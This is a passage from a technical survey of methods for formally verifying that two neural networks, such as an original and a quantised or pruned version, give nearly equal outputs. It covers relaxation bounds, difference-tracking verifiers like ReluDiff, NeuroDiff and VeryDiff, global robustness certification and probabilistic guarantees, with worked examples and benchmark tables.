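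The dual gives the same bound with multipliers of −½ on one copy and ½ on the other. The input terms cancel, the neurons in one copy contribute 1 each, and those in the other contribute nothing. This bound of 2 on the difference between the copies already follows from the fact that f lies between 0 and 2.

A tighter relaxation doesn't necessarily improve the bound on the difference. The inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, which relax each neuron over its inputs, gave the exact bound f ≤ 2. But at (0, 0) their upper limits on both ReLUs equal 1, the same as in the triangle relaxation, so the bound on the difference is still 2. A relaxation has to be tight only where f is largest to bound the maximum of f, but it has to be tight at every input to compare f with a copy.

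Relaxing both neurons of each copy together lowers the bound to 1. At (0, 0), this relaxation still allows the average of the outputs at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are 2 and 0. Only a joint relaxation of all four neurons gives the true answer, zero, because it also restricts which outputs can occur together in the two copies.

| Method | Upper bound on f | Upper bound on f − f |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | 4 |
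| DeepPoly | 3 | 3 |
| Zonotopes for each copy, then subtraction | 3 | 2 |
| Linear program, or best dual bound | 3 | 2 |
| Each neuron relaxed over its inputs | 2 | 2 |
| Both neurons of each copy relaxed together | 2 | 1 |
| True maximum | 2 | 0 |

DeepPoly does worse than the linear program here because its lower lines have slope 0. With a slope of ½, the same backward pass would give 2.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses the same network, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Subtracting the zonotopes of two copies bounds the difference in their outputs by [−1, 1], while tracking the difference gives exactly zero. The first interval is wider than it needs to be because the paper's error term for the unstable neuron is twice as large as necessary. The standard zonotope rule gives [−0.5, 0.5]. Triangles give the same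 interval on this box, where only ReLU(x1 − x2) is unstable.

### What splitting has to make up for

Branch and bound can remove the error. If the verifier splits the box on the signs of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, each split fixes the matching neurons in both copies, because both copies receive the same input. The product network is then linear in each of the four cases, and the two copies cancel exactly.

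The number of cases the verifier must check depends on τ. With τ = 2.5, the first bound is enough, so the verifier doesn't need to split. With τ = 0.5, it needs all four cases, because after a split on only one neuron, the other can still add 1 to the bound. By comparison, proving f ≤ 2.5 for a single copy took three cases. In a larger network, many unstable neurons can each add to the bound, so for a small τ the verifier may have to split on nearly all of them, even if the two networks are identical.

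Splitting the input instead of the neurons has a similar problem. A box with sides of length s, crossed only by the line x1 = x2, still allows a difference of s/2. To prove a smaller τ, the verifier needs smaller boxes all along both diagonals of the square, and halving τ roughly doubles their number.

### Identical networks and a rounded one

As a basic test of existing verifiers, Paulsen and colleagues joined two copies of a network and tried to prove with each one that the outputs differ by less than a small τ. DeepPoly could not prove this, and extra time wouldn't have helped because it doesn't split the problem.

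ReluVal does split the input ranges, halving them when the final bound is too loose. It describes each neuron by a lower and an upper formula in terms of the inputs, and replaces the formulas with fixed numbers when a ReLU is unstable. With enough splits its bounds become as accurate as desired, so it should eventually pass the test for any positive τ. But it ran out of time after several hours, while ReluDiff, which Paulsen and colleagues built to follow the difference between the two networks from neuron to neuron, needed less than a second.

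They also compared a small network with a quantised version whose weights were rounded to whole numbers. The network has two inputs, one ranging from 4 to 6 and the other from 1 to 5, and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each. The table gives the bounds on the difference before any splitting.

| Method | Bounds on the difference | Width |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal on each network, then subtraction | [−25.76, 22.93] | 48.69 |
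| ReluVal on the product network | [−21.36, 19.13] | 40.49 |
| Difference tracking | [−0.53, 6.81] | 7.34 |

Comparing the intervals' widths is safest, because the paper's formulas imply that the product network's interval bounds f − f′, while the tracked interval bounds f′ − f.

Joining the networks narrowed the interval by only 17%, and ReluVal's formulas explain why. Its upper formula is −1.1·x1 − x2 + 19.53 for the original network and −x1 − x2 + 20 for the rounded one. The terms in x1 and x2 nearly cancel when the verifier subtracts one network from the other. The constants 19.53 and 20 are the upper ends of ranges that start at zero, which ReluVal substituted for the outputs of unstable neurons. These ranges don't cancel because they no longer depend on x1 and x2, so the verifier has to allow one network's neuron to output 0 while its counterpart outputs almost 20.

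## Bounding the difference between two networks directly

The bounds in the last section were loose because the verifier relaxed each network separately and subtracted only at the end. ReluDiff, a verifier by Paulsen and colleagues, subtracts at every layer instead. It pairs each neuron of the original network f with the neuron in the same position in the modified network f′, and bounds the difference between their values before moving to the next layer. Both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at zero.

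### Carrying the difference through a layer

Suppose a neuron outputs a in the original network and a′ in the modified one, and the next layer multiplies these values by the weights w and w′. The two products differ by

w′a′ − wa = w′(a′ − a) + (w′ − w)a

The two networks' contributions through a connection differ by the difference in the input neuron's value times the new weight, plus the neuron's old value times the change in weight. ReluDiff sums these differences over all the connections into a neuron. If the networks are identical, both terms are zero at every layer, so a single pass proves that the outputs are equal.

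Next comes the ReLU. Let z and z′ be the values that enter it in the two networks, and let d = z′ − z. The result depends on whether each neuron is active, inactive or unstable:

| Original neuron | Modified neuron | Difference between the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 |
| Active | Active | d |
| Inactive | Active | z′ |
| Active | Inactive | −z |
| Inactive | Unstable | Between 0 and the upper limit of z′ |
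| Unstable | Inactive | Between 0 and minus the upper limit of z |
| Active | Unstable | The larger of −z and d |
| Unstable | Active | The smaller of z′ and d |
| Unstable | Unstable | Between 0 and d |

The last row holds because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers and never moves them further apart. ReluDiff can keep a formula in terms of the network's inputs in the first four rows, but it replaces the formula with fixed limits in the other five.

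To see this on the two-ReLU example, raise the weight of x1 in the first neuron from 1 to 1.1:

f′(x1, x2) = ReLU(1.1·x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

1. The inputs of the two networks are equal, so the old difference is zero.
2. In the first neuron, the weight change contributes 0.1·x1, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Nothing changes in the second neuron.
3. Both ReLUs are unstable in both networks. The first pair's outputs differ by at most 0.1, and the second pair's outputs are equal.
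4. The output weights are all 1, so f′ − f lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

The upper limit is exact, because f′(1, 0) = 2.1 and f(1, 0) = 2. The true lower limit is −1/11, or about −0.09. Separate triangles for the same pair of networks give an upper bound of 2.05.

If the first ReLU's output weight also rises from 1 to 1.05, the limit on the difference depends on that ReLU's old output too. The limit becomes 1.05 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.205, and the two networks differ by this much at (1, 1).

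The published algorithm uses a looser upper limit when d can have either sign, and in this example that limit would be 2.1 instead of 0.1. A footnote gives the tighter limit, which Paulsen and colleagues had not yet proved when they submitted the paper.

### Splitting the inputs

When the limits are too wide, ReluDiff tests some sample inputs for a counterexample. If it finds none, it halves the range of one input and bounds each half separately. Earlier verifiers chose the input with the most influence on the output, but an input can strongly influence both networks and barely affect the difference between them. ReluDiff therefore computes limits on the gradient of each network, subtracts them, and multiplies the result for each input by the width of that input's range. It splits the input with the largest product.

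In one small network from the paper, x1 ranges from 0 to 1.5 and x2 from −0.5 to 0.5. The output depends more on x1, so the older verifier ReluVal would split x1. But the gradients of the two networks differ by only 0.1 for x1 and by up to 1 for x2, so ReluDiff splits x2. Splitting the less useful input would slow verification, but the bound would still be correct.

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks whose weights they had reduced from 32 to 16 bits. The networks came from ACAS Xu, MNIST and the task of recognising human activities from a phone's motion sensors. Each of the three tools had 30 minutes per property, and the two other than ReluDiff received product networks. The table shows how many properties each tool proved.

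| Problems | Total | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| MNIST, every pixel changes by up to 3 grey levels | 300 | 222 | 47 | 34 |
| MNIST, three pixels take any value | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| Human activity | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 842 | 745 | 413 | 322 |

The tools differed little when only three pixels could change, since few neurons are then unstable. ReluDiff, which tracks the difference between the networks, did better when all the inputs could vary. On one ACAS Xu property, it finished all 42 networks in under a minute after examining about 66,000 boxes of inputs. ReluVal examined more than 66 million boxes in over six hours and left eight networks unproved.

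Reducing weights to 16 bits changes them very little, so this was a favourable test for ReluDiff. Even so, when every pixel could change, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 properties on the largest network, which had 4,096 hidden neurons.

### Sloping limits and shared coefficients

ReluDiff loses information whenever it replaces a formula with fixed limits. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, replaced many of these limits with formulas that still depend on the input difference d. If d ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the difference after the ReLU satisfies

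l(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z + d) − ReLU(z) ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l)

To see why this helps, suppose the weight of x1 in the example's second neuron also changes, from 1 to 0.9. The input differences are then 0.1·x1 in the first neuron and −0.1·x1 in the second. The fixed limits are 0.1 each, or 0.2 in total. The sloping limits are 0.05·x1 + 0.05 and −0.05·x1 + 0.05. When the next layer adds these two limits, the x1 terms cancel and leave 0.1, which is the exact maximum.

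NeuroDiff also adds a variable for some hidden neurons to represent the difference between the neuron's outputs in the two networks. When later layers both add and subtract this difference, the terms can cancel. Extra variables take time to process, and too many can make the result worse, so NeuroDiff uses a heuristic to choose where to add them.

Paulsen and Wang compare the methods on a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, whose weights they rounded to whole numbers:

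| Method | Limits on f′ − f |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds, then subtraction | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| Sloping limits | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| Sloping limits and one new variable | [−1.65, 1.18] |

Teuber and colleagues built VeryDiff, which applies the same idea to zonotopes. It computes three zonotopes together, one for each network and one for the difference, and all three share the coefficients that describe the input. For an affine layer, it uses the same rule as ReluDiff. When a neuron is unstable in both networks, it keeps a fraction of the old difference and adds one new coefficient to cover the error. In the example with one changed weight, the difference before the first ReLU is 0.1·e1, where e1 is the coefficient for x1. After the ReLU it is 0.05·e1 + 0.05·e5, where e5 is the new coefficient, so it is again at most 0.1.

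VeryDiff splits only the inputs, so it has no guarantee of completeness. With two minutes per problem, it still proved more properties than NeuroDiff on pruned networks, with 169 versus 121 on ACAS Xu and 457 versus 410 on MNIST. On problems both tools solved, VeryDiff was 43 times faster on ACAS Xu and 4.5 times faster on MNIST, in the median.

### Choosing the same class

Two classifiers can be equivalent within a small τ and still predict different classes. If one scores two classes 1.00 and 0.99 and the other scores them 0.99 and 1.00, each score differs by only 0.01, but the top class changes. A user who cares only about the predicted class needs top-1 equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference doesn't help to prove it. On pruned MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved top-1 equivalence in 885 cases with difference tracking and 895 without it. On networks pruned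 and then retrained, it proved 1,401 cases with tracking and 1,433 without.

The reason is that top-1 equivalence has to hold even for inputs that the original network barely assigns to its chosen class. Suppose class A leads class B by a margin m in the original network, and the modification can lower this margin by up to 0.1. The new margin is then at least m − 0.1. When m is below 0.1, this lower bound is negative, and the verifier can't rule out a change of class. A tighter limit on the difference doesn't solve this unless the verifier can show that the margin never falls. Any proof therefore has to come mainly from the bounds on the modified network itself, which VeryDiff computes anyway. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limitation applies to every form of difference tracking.

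Their alternative requires agreement only where the original network is confident. Classifiers commonly turn scores into probabilities with softmax, and the top probability serves as the network's confidence. If that confidence is at least p, the winning score must lead every other score by at least

ln(p/(1 − p))

For p = 0.9 this lead is about 2.2. The modified network then chooses the same class as long as the modification lowers each margin by at most 2.2, so a limit on the difference is useful again. The condition on the scores is equivalent to the condition on the confidence when there are two classes, but with five classes it also includes some inputs with confidence as low as 69%, so VeryDiff sometimes has to prove more than the user asked for.

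The main test was a particle physics task, sorting sprays of particles, called jets, at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The classifier has to keep up with the experiment, which favors small networks. Teuber and colleagues trained four networks for this task, then pruned and retrained each in ten ways. The 40 pairs of original and pruned networks, combined with several input regions and confidence thresholds, gave 1,600 problems. VeryDiff found real counterexamples for 1,427 of them, which is unsurprising because the accuracy of several pruned networks had fallen from about 75% to below 50%. It proved agreement in 77 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the cases that both proved, VeryDiff's median speedup was 324-fold.

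These proofs can cover much larger regions than a small ball around one image. But they depend on the original network's confidence, which may be misplaced, and the guarantee may apply to few inputs if the threshold is very high.

### Whether general verifiers are enough

Teuber and colleagues report that in 2024 Habeeb and Prabhakar challenged the need for specialised tools with a method that relies on product networks. If modern general verifiers can handle product networks well, comparing two networks doesn't require separate software. Teuber and colleagues argue that their own results settle the question in favour of specialised tools when the networks have similar weights. They used α,β-CROWN to represent the general approach and did not run Habeeb and Prabhakar's method.

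They also tested a version of VeryDiff that does not track differences and instead subtracts the two networks' zonotopes at the end. The table gives the number of proofs.

| Networks and property | Problems | VeryDiff | Without difference tracking | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, pruned; equivalence within 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 149 | 121 |
| MNIST, pruned; equivalence within 1 | 701 | 352 | 23 | 175 |
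| Particle jets, pruned and retrained; agreement when confident | 1,600 | 77 | 73 | 18 |

Difference tracking was decisive on MNIST, where the networks have 784 inputs. On the other two sets, VeryDiff proved almost as much without it and still did far better than α,β-CROWN. Most of VeryDiff's lead on those sets must therefore come from something else, probably the speed of its zonotopes and the small number of inputs to split. The particle networks have only 16 inputs, and the ACAS Xu networks have five. The comparison also limited α,β-CROWN to a single CPU thread, although it is designed for graphics processors.

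General verifiers do better when the networks are not equivalent. On the MNIST problems, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff found 62, probably because α,β-CROWN starts with a strong attack. A user could run such an attack first and then a difference-tracking verifier.

No method can quickly compare every pair of ReLU networks unless P = NP. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning et al., 2021) proves that deciding equivalence within τ is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check, namely a single input on which the outputs differ by τ or more. It is complete for coNP because a comparison can encode any ordinary verification problem. The proof compares the network to be verified with a copy that has extra neurons encoding the specification, so determining whether the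 two differ by at least τ answers the original question. Because the second network contains a copy of the first, shared structure alone doesn't make the worst case easy.

Agreement when confident, like top-1 equivalence, is at least as hard, but the argument that places the other two problems in coNP doesn't apply to softmax.

### One network on two inputs

Difference tracking can also compare one network's outputs on two different inputs. A network is globally robust if any two inputs in a large region that are within ε of each other give outputs within a stated distance. An ordinary certificate fixes one of the two inputs, such as a test image. A global guarantee lets both vary, so it also covers unseen inputs in the region.

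The calculation starts with all weight changes set to zero and a difference of up to ε in every input. In the two-ReLU example with ε = 0.1, the value entering each ReLU can change by up to 0.2. The resulting bound on the change in the output is 0.4 with fixed limits and 0.3 with sloping limits, while the true maximum is 0.2.

Wang, Huang and Zhu, in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, put the sloping limits into a linear program with two copies of the network and a variable for the difference between each pair of matching neurons. In their small example, the output can change by at most 0.2 in either direction. A linear program that connects the copies only at the input and output gives limits of −2.85 and 1.5, while the interleaved version gives −0.275 and 0.275.

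They also combined this encoding with exact treatment of a few chosen neurons. On a network with 64 neurons, this method took 50 seconds, while exact solvers could not finish in 24 hours. On networks with up to 5,824 hidden neurons, it took under five hours, and its bounds were less than three times the largest change an attack could cause.

Wang and colleagues then applied the method to a simulated car that uses a camera and a network to estimate its distance from the car ahead. Their analysis of the controller showed that the car stays safe if the estimate is wrong by at most 0.14. They certified that changes of up to 2/255 in the pixels alter the estimate by at most 0.0568. The network's own error was at most 0.0730 on a dataset, which brings the total to 0.1298, below the limit of 0.14. But they did not prove that 0.0730 is the maximum for all images, so the safety argument holds only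 if no other image gives a larger error.

SABRE, the branch-and-bound verifier of Fukuda and colleagues, splits on whether a neuron's value rises or falls between the two inputs. In the example, knowing the sign of each neuron's change reduces the bound from 0.3 to the exact value of 0.2. If both values rise, the output changes by at most twice the change in x1, which is 0.2. If only one rises, that neuron contributes at most 0.2 and the other adds nothing. SABRE uses the dual bound to estimate which split will help most.

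On 817 problems, a verifier without splitting solved 115. SABRE solved a further 204, while the best version that split individual neurons solved another 98. On CIFAR-10, SABRE solved 23 and splitting individual neurons solved 31. SABRE did worst there when the two inputs were very close together. The network also had many unstable neurons. SABRE is also incomplete, because knowing whether a neuron's value rises doesn't determine whether the neuron is active.

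### Weaker and one-sided guarantees

A modified network doesn't have to copy the original's mistakes. In *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2025) try to prove that, for every input in a region, one network is right whenever another is. Their examples include small networks for wearable or implanted devices that detect heart problems or epileptic seizures. The device's network should recognise every case that the larger medical network recognises, and it may recognise more.

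For each rival class, the proof uses a linear program to minimise the margin of the device's network minus the margin of the reference network. If the minimum is positive for every rival, the device's network is right wherever the reference network is. Guarantees from a first network to a second and from the second to a third together give a guarantee from the first to the third. Baninajjar and colleagues prove that giving both networks the same input produces bounds at least as tight as subtracting two separately computed ranges. But the linear program still relaxes the hidden neurons of each network separately, so its bounds have the looseness described in the previous section.

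*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) weakens the guarantee in another way, by requiring the outputs to be close on at least a given share of the inputs, such as 99%, instead of all of them. It first finds linear limits on the difference and then bounds the probability that a random input keeps the difference within the tolerance. Earlier probabilistic verifiers used Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of each random quantity. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance and gives a tighter result when most differences are small.

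In their illustration, x is uniform between −1 and 1, the difference between the outputs lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at least 0.139 that the difference is within tolerance, and Bernstein's inequality raises this bound to 0.236. Both bounds are far from tight. The upper formula never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one stays above −0.5 for x above −0.56, so the probability is at least 0.78. This direct calculation is easy with one input but much harder with hundreds, so the inequalities are useful there. With either method, a guarantee for 99% of random inputs doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for the other 1%.

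Equivalence proofs can also test explanations of how a network works. Interpretability researchers, who study networks' internal mechanisms, sometimes claim that a small part of a network, called a circuit, is responsible for its behaviour on some task. Running the circuit on samples can support this claim but can't prove it for a whole region. A verifier can treat the circuit as a second network and bound the difference between its output and the full network's. In the two-ReLU example, the circuit ReLU(x1 + x2) equals f throughout the region where x1 is between −1 and 0 and x2 is between 0 and 1, because the other ReLU is inactive there. On the full square, the circuit's output can be wrong by 2. Difference tracking is hard to apply to circuits because removing most of a network changes its weights a lot.

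### Reusing a certificate

A bound on the difference can save a user from verifying the modified network from scratch. If every score changes by at most τ, the margin between the correct class and a rival falls by at most 2τ, because the correct class's score can fall by τ while the rival's rises by τ. If a verifier has proved that the original network's margin is above 2τ throughout a perturbation set, the modified network is robust on that set too.

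For example, if the certified margin is 0.5 and each score changes by at most 0.2, the new margin is at least 0.1. If each score can change by 0.3, the new margin could be as low as −0.1, and the old certificate no longer proves that the new network is robust. For a single output, the limit is τ instead of 2τ. In the running example, f is at most 2 and f′ differs from it by at most 0.1, so f′ is at most 2.1 and f′ ≤ 2.5 needs no new proof.

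The bound τ has to hold over the whole perturbation set, not only on test images. The original verifier also has to report how large a margin it proved, because a plain "robust" could mean a margin of almost zero. If 2τ is slightly larger than that margin, bounding the change in the margin directly, as Baninajjar and colleagues do, can help, because a modification that raises two scores by the same amount doesn't change the margin between them.

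Randomised smoothing allows a similar shortcut. If the two base networks disagree on at most a fraction q of the noisy copies of an input, the probability of the leading class falls by at most q. Suppose the original network gives class A with probability at least 0.99, and the two networks agree on all of 1,000 fresh noisy copies. With 99.9% confidence, q is below 0.7%, so the new network gives class A with probability at least 0.983. For σ = 0.5, the certified radius falls from 1.16 to 1.06. This takes 1,000 runs of each network instead of 100,000 runs of the new one, but the failure probabilities of the two estimates add up.

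### When difference tracking fails

Difference tracking works only if the neurons it pairs compute similar things. Swapping the two ReLUs in the example leaves the function the same, but a verifier that pairs neurons by position now compares x1 + x2 with x1 − x2. It bounds the output difference by 4 with fixed limits and by 2 with sloping limits, although the true difference is zero. Two networks trained from different random starting weights usually have this problem throughout.

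Pruned networks are easier to handle because a verifier can fill the gaps with neurons that always output zero. Li and colleagues say that earlier tools could not do this, but Paulsen and Wang had already described removing a neuron by setting its incoming weights to zero.

For networks with different structures, Teuber and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 that does not pair neurons. It cuts the input region into pieces on which the first network is linear, then cuts each piece further until the second network is linear too. The difference between the networks is then linear on each piece, so a linear program can find its maximum there. The method works badly for nearly identical networks, because their matching ReLUs cut the region along almost the same line and leave very thin pieces between the cuts. In the later VeryDiff tests, it proved 37 of the 306 ACAS Xu properties and none of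 the 701 on MNIST.

Larger weight changes also reduce the benefit. On networks that classify grains of rice, difference tracking often made VeryDiff more than 100 times faster when the absolute weight changes added up to less than 20. The speedup was smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two, because errors build up from layer to layer.

The networks in all these comparisons are small by current standards, with fewer than 10,000 neurons each, and nearly all use ReLUs. Rounding errors in the program that runs the network are a further problem, especially for quantised networks, where they may be nearly as large as the changes under study. Teuber and colleagues left the 16-bit networks out of their tests because no available equivalence verifier, including their own, accounts properly for such errors.
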